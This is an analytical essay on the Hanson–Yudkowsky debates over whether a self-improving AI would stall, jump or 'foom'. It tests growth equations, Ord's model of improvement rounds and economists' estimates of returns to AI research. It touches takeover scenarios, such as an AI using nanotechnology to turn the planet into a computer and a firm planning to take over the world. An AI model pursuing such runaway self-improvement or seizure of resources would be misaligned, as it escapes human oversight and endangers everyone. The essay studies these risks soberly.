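Hanson had asked why a breakthrough was plausible and not just one of many logical possibilities. Nobody can answer that from the equations without specifying what A, B and C look like. On 25 September, Hanson complained that Yudkowsky kept repeating his claim about the sum without explaining why one outcome was more realistic than another. Yudkowsky responded by reposting his premises about small and large gains, and by 28 September Hanson thought the two of them seemed "to be going in circles".

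### A curve that produces jumps

A small numerical example can show what kind of curve Yudkowsky needed. Let p, e and i be power, efficiency and intelligence, all measured in orders of magnitude, so that an increase of 1 means ten times as much. Suppose that intelligence is simply power multiplied by efficiency. On this scale, multiplying becomes adding:

i = p + e

Efficiency here has the broad meaning from the 1998 web page, which includes new architectures. Suppose the efficiency an AI can attain rises in steps with its intelligence, i. It is 0 when i is below 2, 1 when i is at least 2 but below 4, and 3 when i is 4 or more. For example, the AI might learn to optimize its routines at 2 and come to understand its architecture at 4.

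With p = 1.9 and no efficiency gains yet, i is 1.9, just short of the first step, so the AI stalls immediately. With p = 2, the AI can attain an efficiency of 1, which raises i to 3, but it finds nothing new there. With p = 3, the first step raises i to 4, which is just enough for the second step, and i ends at 6.

In a second AI, the same kind of feedback follows a straight line, e = 0.5i. Each increase in intelligence leads to another half as large, so if the first increase is p, the total approaches 2p.

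| Power p | Path of the AI with the stepped curve | Where it stalls | Where the AI with e = 0.5i levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 2.9 | 2.9, 3.9 | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 | 3, 4, 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 6.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

Raising p from 1.9 to 2 takes 26% more computing power and multiplies the first AI's intelligence by about 13. The same 26% increase from 2.9 to 3 multiplies it by about 126. Between 2 and 2.9, its intelligence grows only in proportion to its computing power. At the 1998 rate of one doubling every eighteen months, the two jumps would be about five years apart. Yudkowsky described this pattern, which also fits his remark that adjusting the level of power might make an AI bottleneck almost anywhere.

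For the second AI, 26% more power always raises intelligence by about 58%. It goes from 4 to 6 as p goes from 2 to 3, without jumping or stalling. The second AI has feedback at every level, and at p = 3 it is exactly as intelligent as the first AI.

Programmers can also trigger a jump. If they make the first AI's code 26% more efficient by hand while p is 1.9, i rises to 2. The AI can then raise its own efficiency to 1, which raises i to 2.9 on the same hardware. So at p = 1.9, i can settle at either of two levels, and a small improvement by the programmers can move it from the lower to the higher.

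Progress can alternate between jumps and stalls even without perfectly vertical steps, which real curves would not have. On this scale, the loop gain is the slope of e plotted against i. If the slope is above 1 over some stretch and below 1 on either side of it, the AI will stall, jump and stall again. If the slope varies only between 0.2 and 0.8, each tenfold increase in power adds between 1.25 and 5 orders of magnitude of intelligence, so progress speeds up and slows down but does not jump while power is fixed. If the slope is constant and above 1, the AI never stalls.

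Progress would therefore alternate between jumps and stalls only if the curve's slope rises and falls, and feedback alone does not produce such a curve. Yudkowsky's guess about architecture was a guess about where the curve is steep, and the case for jumps depends much more on that guess than on the feedback loop.

A single curve may also be too simple. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes around 30 sublevels on which an AI could improve itself, from hardware to its master algorithm, with diminishing returns on each. If the steps came at different points on each sublevel, the AI would probably make many small jumps instead of a few large ones. According to the same paper, an AI would prefer evolutionary changes to revolutionary ones, which would also make large redesigns less common.

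### Who opens up new design space

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, which Yudkowsky wrote in 2002, was published as a chapter of *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007). Yudkowsky now calls everything he produced up to 2002 "completely obsolete", which includes the chapter and the 1998 messages. The chapter is still worth reading on this question because it replaces the single architectural threshold with a more gradual account.

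The argument starts from the difference between weak self-improvement, in which the improver stays the same, and strong self-improvement, in which the improver gets better too. Yudkowsky thought that the exponential growth of human culture, which is weak self-improvement, gave no reason to expect a seed AI's later progress to be at most exponential.

The AI would take over its own improvement one component at a time. After it improves a component, any later gain in the AI's intelligence may let it improve that component again, but this second round may not be enough to produce a third. If the AI can work on only a few small components, the extra rounds add little compared with the programmers' work. The loop gain would then start low and rise as the AI handles more of its own code.

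The chapter divides this development into "epochs". At first the AI has only a few rigid routines, like an optimizing compiler. Later it can search for improvements, but each further improvement takes exponentially more computing power, and it can find only limited kinds of improvement. At both stages, the AI stalls in the way Yudkowsky described in 1998.

In the next epoch, the AI understands programming well enough to see many possible improvements at any time, though they may all be minor. Before it has made them all, the programmers usually make it more intelligent, which lets it see new ones. Only the programmers can open up new parts of the design space (the range of possible designs for the AI). The AI still makes slow gains through its own work, which is hard to reconcile with the 1998 claim that slow gains come only from programmers or added power. The programmers set the overall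 pace, and if they improved the AI regularly, its progress could look quite steady.

In the last of these epochs, the AI's own changes sometimes, but not always, make it intelligent enough to open up new design space. Yudkowsky called the next threshold open-ended self-improvement. From that point on, by the time the AI has used up the improvements it can see, it has always become intelligent enough to see more, and it can continue without programmers.

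A separate series of epochs describes how well the AI understands code. At first it can only transform a program without changing the underlying method. Later it recognises when two different pieces of code serve the same purpose, and later still it can invent and test new algorithms. In the final epoch it understands how its source code gives rise to its intelligence, and can invent a new cognitive process and fit it into the whole. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant in 1998 by understanding architecture, which he guessed would carry the AI all the way. According to the chapter, the AI's inventions at this stage won't necessarily be better than what it already has. An AI could therefore understand its architecture and still depend on its programmers for progress.

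Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had any idea at what point self-improvement would become open-ended, or how fast an AI would progress after that. When the chapter came out, every attempt to build such a system had stalled. *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) reports that many AI researchers had concluded that unlimited self-improvement was impossible and called belief in it the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepted the evidence about particular programs but doubted that it applied to all possible ones. Evolution also searches for improvements and builds on them, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. Hall inferred that some technique keeps the search manageable as organisms become more complex, and that programmers could probably adapt it for software. Yudkowsky also took encouragement from evolution, which had produced general intelligence without any intelligence to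 guide it, though he noted that it had taken a very long time.

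## The claim that growth must be either flat or sharp

On 24 September 1998, Yudkowsky offered a more general argument, which would have made it unnecessary to guess where the curve is steep. He wrote that for "any reasonable function f()" of optimization and intelligence, solving the equation

y′ = f(y)

gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". Here y is the AI's level of ability and y′ is the rate at which it rises, which depends on the level already reached. His reason was again that each gain either leads to further gains or doesn't. If he was right, feedback alone would produce jumps and stalls.

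### Trying some simple functions

Powers of y are the easiest functions to test. In the equation y′ = y^r, the returns parameter r determines how much a higher level speeds up further improvement. With r = 0, the AI improves at the same rate at every level. With r = 1, doubling the AI's level doubles its rate of improvement.

If y starts at 1 and r = 0.5, dividing both sides of the equation by √y and integrating gives 2√y = t + 2, so y = (1 + t/2)². The same method with r = 1.5 gives y = 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite at t = 2.

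| r | Solution | Level at t = 1 | Level at t = 1.9 | Level at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 2 | 2.9 | 11 |
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 2.3 | 3.8 | 36 |
| 1 | e^t | 2.7 | 6.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1.5 | 1/(1 − t/2)² | 4 | 400 | infinite from t = 2 |

With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. With r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time.

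The curve for r = 0.5 is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim. The AI improves faster as it gets better, without ever stalling or jumping.

Yudkowsky preferred to add up separate increments, since an AI works in finite steps. He told Hanson that he could see no realistic way to get a steady rate of improvement from such a series: "Flat, yes, jumps, yes, but not a constant derivative." But an AI that gains √I units in each round, where I is its current intelligence, improves at an almost steady rate. Starting from level 100, it gains 10 units, then 10.5, 11 and 11.5. Its loop gain starts at about 1.05 and approaches 1 without falling below it.

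The claim holds for some functions. The stepped curve in the earlier example produces both stalls and jumps, and any AI will level off if f falls to zero. Yudkowsky needed a reason to think a real AI's function would be of this kind.

### Hanson's objections

Yudkowsky also reasoned that when people of constant intelligence develop technology, the rate of progress is proportional to the technology they already have, so technology grows exponentially. If technology also raised intelligence, he thought a more realistic model would be y′ = e^y, where y is technology (he wrote it as t′ = e^t). If y is 0 at time t = 0, the solution is y = −ln(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

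Hanson replied that calling a model more realistic was not a detailed enough argument. He added that even if the form was correct, the equation should include constants, as in y′ = a·e^(b(y + c)), and that with some values substantial growth could take centuries. For example, if a is 0.01, b is 0.5, c is 0 and time is in years, technology, y, reaches only 1.4 after 100 years and becomes infinite after 200.

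Later the same day, Yudkowsky agreed that the model was "just as worthless" as an argument from Moore's law that he had already given up. He didn't think any simple equation for growth rates had real value, and he asked Hanson to return to the main argument, about feedback into the system. He was right to drop the model, but "flat or sharp" was also a claim about a simple growth equation. Without such an equation, the existence of feedback doesn't determine how fast growth will be.

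Yudkowsky's other defence was that a sufficiently intelligent AI could develop nanotechnology and turn the planet into a computer, which he would count as explosive growth. Hanson answered that the question was how fast this would happen, so Yudkowsky had to argue about rates rather than eventual consequences. Many systems have feedback without growing explosively. Hanson did not object to simple models, but said Yudkowsky had not explained why his were better than equally simple ones without an explosion.

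Later on 25 September, Hanson restated the objection mathematically, using C, the AI's rate of success at raising its own intelligence. If C is a concave function of intelligence, each extra unit of intelligence adds less to the rate than the one before, and growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, each unit adds more and growth is faster than exponential, though it "may still be very slow for a long time". Many functions are neither. C might be convex at low levels of intelligence and concave at high ones, so growth would speed up and later ease off. Hanson asked why a strongly convex C was more realistic than the alternatives.

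This rule is a good guide, though the exact test is whether the percentage growth rate, f(y)/y, rises or falls as y increases. With r = 0.5 it falls, and with r = 1.5 it rises.

### The keyhole

Yudkowsky revived the claim in 2008, when he and Hanson debated whether an AI could "foom", or improve itself explosively. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, posted on 1 December that year, Yudkowsky argued that a process that is good at improving other processes should either flatline or foom when applied to itself. He thought progress at anything like a human pace was extremely unlikely. In the sequel, *Hard Takeoff*, he wrote that only an "exactly right law of diminishing returns" would let an AI through the "soft takeoff keyhole".

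Yudkowsky supported this with the earlier bond comparison. Spending the interest makes the total earned rise in a straight line, y = mt, while reinvesting it gives y′ = my and exponential growth. In general, feedback turns y = F(t) into y′ = F(y). He thought that natural selection, acting with roughly constant pressure, had improved brains at a steady or accelerating rate, and that technology had since grown exponentially or faster. An AI that rewrites its own mind would add feedback to such a curve, and he thought it would be very odd if the result still looked like ordinary human progress.

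He was probably right that the shape of the curve would change, but the new shape need not be extreme. Applying the transformation to y = √t, a curve that keeps slowing down, gives y′ = √y, which is the r = 0.5 case above. At t = 10 the original curve has reached 3.2 and the new one, starting from 1, has reached 36. Feedback has turned slowing growth into accelerating growth that is still slower than exponential. (In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky said that with sublinear returns the version with feedback would be slower than the original, but in this example it is faster.)

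His case is stronger if several quantities each speed up the others' growth. The essay *Why AI may not foom* tries a model in which an AI has cognitive ability c and knowledge m about how to think and learn, and each grows at a rate proportional to their product. If the constants are 1, then c′ = m′ = cm. If c and m also both start at 1, they stay equal, so c′ = c² and both become infinite at t = 1. If either stayed fixed, the other would grow only exponentially.

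The general power equation, A′ = kA^r, also gives some idea of how narrow the keyhole is. Here A is the AI's ability and k sets the pace. In the table below, k is chosen so that the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to improve 1,000-fold | Time to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years | about 2,500 years |
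| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20 years | 101 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

For any r between 0.8 and 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes between about 6 and 20 years, so a fairly wide range of r gives growth that is neither flat nor sharp. That range narrows as growth continues, since a millionfold improvement takes anywhere from 7 to 101 years over the same values of r. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore more convincing about the very long run than about the first few doublings above human level.

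The pace of growth matters as much as the exponent. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* objected that in y′ = my, the constant m can take any value, so no line separates fast growth from slow. *Why AI may not foom* gives an example of slow exponential growth, in which AI research begins in 2000 and an AI matches the whole research community in 2080. The AI then adds one year's worth of research per year to a stock of 80, a growth rate of about 1.3%. The essay gives a doubling time of around 58 years (a rate of exactly 1/80 gives nearer 55). This result depends heavily on the assumption that each year of research improves the software by the same amount, but it shows that a self-improving AI could grow exponentially without stalling or exploding.

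In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky restated his claim as a prediction that the AI "will not hit the human timescale keyhole". He reasoned that only a small range of the speeds at which an AI might improve would look moderate to people, just as few places in the universe have temperatures people can live in. This is a claim about probable speeds, so it doesn't require the curve to be flat or sharp. A commenter reasonably objected that the AI's speed isn't drawn at random. People would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and it would depend on the human economy for some time afterwards. Its pace would therefore start close to the human one, although it might not stay there.

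Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky could call a soft takeoff unlikely when he also held that no mathematics could predict the course of a hard one. He answered that these were different problems, since someone who cannot predict an asteroid's exact path may still be able to estimate the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. The distinction is fair, but such an estimate needs some idea of which paths are likely, and he had no comparable model of an AI's path.

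### Hanson's answer in 2008

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools by using them on one another until it can take over the world. He granted that such cycles contribute to growth. Sometimes a set of tools improves quickly because each helps improve the next, but these "storms" usually end soon. According to Hanson, no more than three in human history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

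He thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying UberTool's plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help a team build better tools. His team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky replied that the feedback was too weak because the tools had not sped up the team's toolmaking enough. That may well be true, but then somebody has to measure the strength of an AI's feedback before predicting an explosion.

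Commenting on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson objected that Yudkowsky's equation was "extremely stark" and omitted the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models. Later, in *Foom Debate, Again*, he recommended reviewing many such models and their applications to real cases to learn what speeds or slows growth. A self-improving AI could then be compared with the cases it most resembles. He thought that until people had seen substantial self-improvement by AI, ideas from those cases should shape how they think about AI, rather than the reverse. This is sensible advice for choosing a starting point, but a self-improving AI might still differ from all the earlier cases.

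### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the equation A′ = kA^r, growth that outruns every exponential also reaches infinity at a definite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that this need not be true for other rates of improvement. The time an AI takes to climb from its starting level to a higher one is the sum of the times spent on each small gain. If the AI improves at the rate f(A), a gain of dA takes dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level upwards. If this integral is finite, the curve has a vertical asymptote, which Ord calls a singularity.

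For the function A log A, the integral is infinite, even though the percentage growth rate, log A, rises without limit. An AI that starts at 2.7 and follows A′ = A log A reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and about 530 million after three, but its level always remains finite. Replacing log A with its square is enough to make the integral finite and produce a singularity.

In Ord's example of how A log A might arise, A is the number of AI researchers. If each researcher's contribution is proportional to log A, because they benefit slightly from one another's work, then growth follows this equation. Ord later found that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had made the same case in 2003, partly because Kurzweil doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. A log A growth is still a narrow case, since any tendency for researchers to duplicate work or run out of easy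 ideas could push growth back below it.

Nobody expects a real AI to reach infinite ability. Ord treats a singularity as a sign that the model must stop applying before the date when it predicts infinite ability, though it might fit well over a large range of abilities until then.

### Why the length of each round matters

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so that every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Real feedback involves a delay. Ord points out that when a microphone is 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time it takes to travel back through the air. In AI development, the steps can last months or years.

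With f(A) = A² and a starting level of 2, the continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 0.5. If the AI instead gains A² once per unit of time, its level goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is still much faster than exponential growth, but the level stays finite after any number of steps. It could reach infinity in a finite time only if the steps kept getting shorter.

In Ord's model, growth reaches infinity at a definite time only if the lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Rounds can shrink towards zero too slowly to meet the first condition. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, their total length grows without limit. If they take 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 of a year and so on, infinitely many rounds fit into about 1.64 years. The roboticist Hans Moravec found the same difference for machines that design their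 successors. The series becomes infinite in finite time if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is n times as fast.

The engineers in *Sustained Strong Recursion* who run on the chips they design meet both conditions. Their speed doubles after eighteen calendar months, then after another nine, then after another four and a half, and becomes infinite at three years. Yudkowsky then supposed that chip development would have stalled from 2020 to 2030 in the ordinary world. If the engineers started at human speed in 2008 and doubled in speed every eighteen months of their own time, they would be 256 times as fast when their own clocks reached 2020. The stall would last ten years for them but only two weeks on the calendar, so whether a growth curve looks flat can depend on whose time is used to plot it.

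Ord's conditions give little indication of how dramatic the growth would be. In one of his examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A and the nth round takes 1/n units of time. This process has no singularity, but if A starts at 1, it grows to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after four rounds and 2.1 units of time it has 620 digits. In his other example, the nth round adds only 1/n to A but takes 1/n^1.01 units of time. A reaches infinity after about 100 units, but after 50 units it has risen by only about 69. Anyone living through both processes would surely call the first one sharper. Ord admits that the classification describes the infinite case and may not carry over to the real world.

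Ord doubts that the generation time can get arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the lithography that prints chips might take decades, and designing a better training method might take months, while an AI can redesign the software around a fixed model in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably soon stop producing gains if nothing else changed.

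An AI that doubles its ability each round, with a first round of one year and each later round 10% shorter than the last, would reach infinite ability after ten years. If no round could be shorter than three months, it would reach that minimum after 7.7 years, when it would be about 16,000 times as capable as at the start. It would then double its ability every three months, or improve sixteenfold each year. Ord expects a similar sequence: exponential growth at a human pace, faster-than-exponential growth while the rounds shorten, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

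This makes it hard to tell early where growth is heading. An AI that follows y′ = y^1.5 up to level 100, and y′ = 10y after that, has no singularity, but measurements below 100 would all suggest one. Ord also considers monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, which would be faster than exponential if the pattern continued but would never become infinite. A shrinking doubling time does not prove a singularity either, because it can fall towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Ord therefore recommends that AI companies report their generation times.

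### How the choice of scale changes the answer

Whether growth is sharp also depends on what y measures. The philosophy paper *Against the singularity hypothesis* says that any singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity before making claims about how fast it grows. For intelligence, this means choosing a scale and deciding which abilities count.

Ord's example of chess ratings shows how much the scale matters. On the Elo scale, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 400 points every decade, its rating rises linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a factor of ten each decade.

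Taking the logarithm of a score turns most of the growth curves into slower ones. If A follows A′ = A log A, for example, then log A grows only exponentially. Someone using one scale might therefore report an explosion while someone using the other reported steady progress. A curve that levels off or becomes infinite at a certain time does so on both scales, but the choice of scale affects the description of almost everything between these extremes, which is where Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed.

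Some scales can even create a singularity. If an AI's accuracy rises from 99% to 99.9% and then 99.99%, the average number of tasks per mistake rises from 100 to 1,000 and then 10,000. At 100% accuracy, that number becomes infinite, though the AI has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks. Ord notes that a popular measure from the evaluator METR, the length of task that an AI can complete, works similarly. An AI with an infinite score would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it could still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

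### Efficiency explosions and intelligence explosions

Economic models avoid the problem of scale by using A to represent efficiency. In the resulting efficiency explosion, the number of researchers grows rapidly but their ability stays the same. An intelligence explosion would instead make the researchers more able, and they might have ideas that no number of their predecessors would have had. Ord considers the lack of a good model of intelligence explosions an important gap. Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about intelligence, so evidence about efficiency bears on only part of it.

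Efficiency models do, however, give r a definite meaning. Ord starts from an equation by the economist Charles Jones for how research increases technology:

A′ = δL^λA^(1 − β)

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. If L stays constant, growth is slower than exponential.

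If AIs do the research, L = CA, where C is computing power. Putting this into the equation gives

A′ = δC^λA^(1 + λ − β)

With C fixed, this is A′ = kA^r again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra labour from each gain in efficiency more than makes up for the greater difficulty of finding the next one. For example, r is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, but 0.8 if the values are swapped.

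## Diminishing returns to research

An AI gets better at finding improvements as it becomes more intelligent, but the remaining improvements also get harder to find. In Jones's equation, the first effect outweighs the second if λ is greater than β. Hanson raised the same issue on 25 September 1998, when he asked Yudkowsky why an AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder.

### The list of ideas

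In Hanson's example of an AI with a list of ideas, each success makes the AI 10% better, so it can evaluate and implement any given idea faster. But it tries the easiest ideas first, so later it has to evaluate more ideas for each success, and each success takes more work to implement. Hanson said that in comparable fields, such as computer hardware, the ability to make improvements had not grown faster than the difficulty of making them.

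Suppose that the first success takes a week and that each success makes the AI 10% faster at research. If each success also takes 5% more work than the last, the second takes 0.95 weeks and the third 0.91, and in theory infinitely many fit into 22 weeks. If each instead takes 15% more work than the last, the intervals lengthen by about 4.5% each time. The first 50 successes still make the AI more than a hundred times as fast, but they take three and a half years, and the next one takes nine weeks.

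Yudkowsky accepted that a list would probably behave this way, but answered that an AI whose intelligence had jumped could write a new one. Suppose the AI in the slowing example writes a new list after every 20 successes. The first list takes 32 weeks and makes the AI 6.7 times as fast. If the ideas on later lists need no more work than those on the first, the AI finishes the second list in under five weeks and the third in about five days, even though returns still diminish within each list.

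But if the ideas on each new list need more than 6.7 times as much work as those on the old one, each list takes longer to work through than the last. Writing new lists therefore doesn't remove the problem of increasing difficulty. Its severity now depends on how much harder each list is than the one before. Hanson had already made a similar point about changes to an AI's architecture. Programmers have a list of those too, and they try the best ones first.

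On 28 September, Hanson granted that an AI could add ideas to its list and re-rank them as it progressed, but said the same was true of many familiar processes by which intelligence grows, and these had rarely produced faster-than-exponential growth. He accepted that there was always a "potential" for such growth, but wanted an argument for expecting it in this case.

Hanson was right that feedback is common. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that most technologies arguably have some, but reserves "self-sustaining acceleration" for AI that can speed up its own progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better chips running better chip-design tools. But the chip industry has also needed more engineers and more expensive factories. The lack of an explosion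 there may mean that new ideas quickly became harder to find, or only that little of the industry's output improved its ability to do research.

Human population is a better test, because people make discoveries that in turn increase the number of people. Better farming, for example, feeds more people, who then have more ideas. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that population growth had sped up greatly over the last million years, with the growth rate roughly proportional to the number of people. This is some evidence that a feedback loop can speed up growth even as new ideas get harder to find, although this one took a very long time.

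### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) turned Hanson's demand into a research problem by asking how large the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" are. An AI reinvests when it uses its thinking to obtain more or faster hardware or a better design, and the return is the extra thinking it can then do. The philosopher David Chalmers had stated the condition for an intelligence explosion as a "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

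One of the three possible outcomes Yudkowsky described is an "intelligence fizzle", which happens if k, the multiplication factor in his comparison with a nuclear pile, is well below 1. The argument for this outcome is that most interesting problems need exponentially more computation for each equal step in performance, so w units of work produce only log(w) units of improvement. With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the AI gains 6.908 units. If it adds these to the original 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and further rounds add almost nothing.

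The fizzle argument depends heavily on how one measures performance, because it assumes that one unit of performance is worth one unit of work. A fixed gain in chess rating multiplies the odds of winning, and a fixed gain in research ability might similarly be worth a great deal of extra work.

If k is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up a world economy that was already growing exponentially. Yudkowsky called this "intelligence combustion" and said it was roughly Hanson's view. In the third outcome, an explosion, k is well above 1 and the AI can reinvest quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring existing computers instead of waiting for new chip factories.

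Yudkowsky's main evidence for an intelligence explosion came from human evolution. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improving a brain did not seem to get exponentially harder. Yudkowsky called the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and what was easy for evolution might be hard for engineers. He also repeated his older argument that human culture had grown without improving human brains, so an AI that could improve itself should grow faster.

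He proposed that each side write down its curve of returns and say which historical observations would refute it. Economists have since done something similar for efficiency.

### How many doublings a doubling of research buys

When AIs do the research on fixed hardware, Jones's equation becomes A′ = kA^r, with r = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last.

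Many papers use r for λ/β instead. Both quantities exceed 1 exactly when λ > β, but their values generally differ. For example, if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, 1 + λ − β is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5. To avoid confusion, λ/β is called the returns ratio here.

The returns ratio is popular because researchers can estimate it from growth rates. In Jones's equation for human researchers, the growth rate of efficiency, A′/A, is proportional to L^λA^(−β), where L is research labour. If labour and efficiency have both grown exponentially for a long time, this rate is constant, so the growth of L^λ must exactly offset the fall in A^(−β). That requires λ times the growth rate of labour to equal β times the growth rate of efficiency, so

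λ/β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

The ratio is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far.

Eth and Davidson explain the threshold with a toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double its efficiency, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs 6 papers and the one after that 18 (a returns ratio of 0.63), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If those two doublings need only 3 and 4.5 papers (a returns ratio of 1.71), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

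A ratio below 1 can still allow a lot of progress. Eth and Davidson suppose that efficiency is doubling every month when AI takes over all AI research. With a ratio of 0.7, the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With a ratio of 3, the doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

These figures assume that λ is 1, meaning that researchers never duplicate one another's work. The returns ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. A ratio of 1.5 could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, in which case each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, or from λ = 0.15 and β = 0.1, in which case each takes about 3% less.

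### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's equation to several kinds of software. Their best data came from the chess engine Stockfish. They measured efficiency by how much less computation newer versions needed to play equally well, and research effort by the number of tests developers ran each day. They estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives a returns ratio of 0.83. The standard error was 0.15, so the true ratio could easily be 1.

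These values imply a very mild slowdown. If AI labour could replace the tests, each doubling of efficiency would take only 6% longer than the last, and a thousandfold improvement would take about 13 times as long as the first doubling.

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had data only on the average rate of progress over several years. They measured research effort by the number of people publishing in each field, and combined the data with broad priors on λ and β.

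| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Central returns ratio | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 |
| SAT solvers (programs that solve logical puzzles) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |
| Linear programming (a method of optimization) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 |

The evidence for the highest ratio, the one for SAT solvers, is particularly weak. Their two-year doubling time was inferred from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, summarizes the software results as a ratio of about 1.25.

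Eth and Davidson adjusted the computer vision estimate upwards. They thought that improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, might double the ratio, and that new abilities might double it again, since the original data covered only efficiency. Their best guess was between 1 and 4. They then reduced it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power. The adjustments go in a reasonable direction, but their size is mostly judgement, and the final range leaves the outcome open.

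Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied the method based on publications to language models and again found a central ratio above 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives their figure as 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by staff and computing power at OpenAI, which gives a ratio of about 0.96 with their growth rates. They calculated that allowing for the computing power that experiments need could cut all their estimates to a third, putting every one below 1.

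Tadepalli's October 2026 estimate separates two conditions that earlier models combined. In the standard equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could match a leading AI researcher. Tadepalli finds this implausible and adds a second requirement. Besides becoming more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, AI must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough that people do not slow down the research.

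Tadepalli estimates that software efficiency on fixed tasks improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year, while research staff at leading AI companies grow by a factor of about 2.4. Dividing the logarithm of the first rate by that of the second gives a returns ratio of 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

For the second condition, Tadepalli uses METR's measure of the length of task that an AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli calculates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli then counts only the share of this progress due to software and adjusts for how far fast work on some tasks can make up for slow work on others. The resulting ratio, which also has to exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating, is 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

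Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew the inputs from their plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of the simulations, and knowing its true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together.

The efficiency ratio is also sensitive to the method. Dividing growth rates works well only if both rates have been steady for a long time, but staff numbers at AI companies have surged since late 2022. For Stockfish, where Erdil and colleagues could compare methods, simple division gave 2.4 instead of 0.83. A much smaller error would be enough to move Tadepalli's 1.07 well above or below the threshold.

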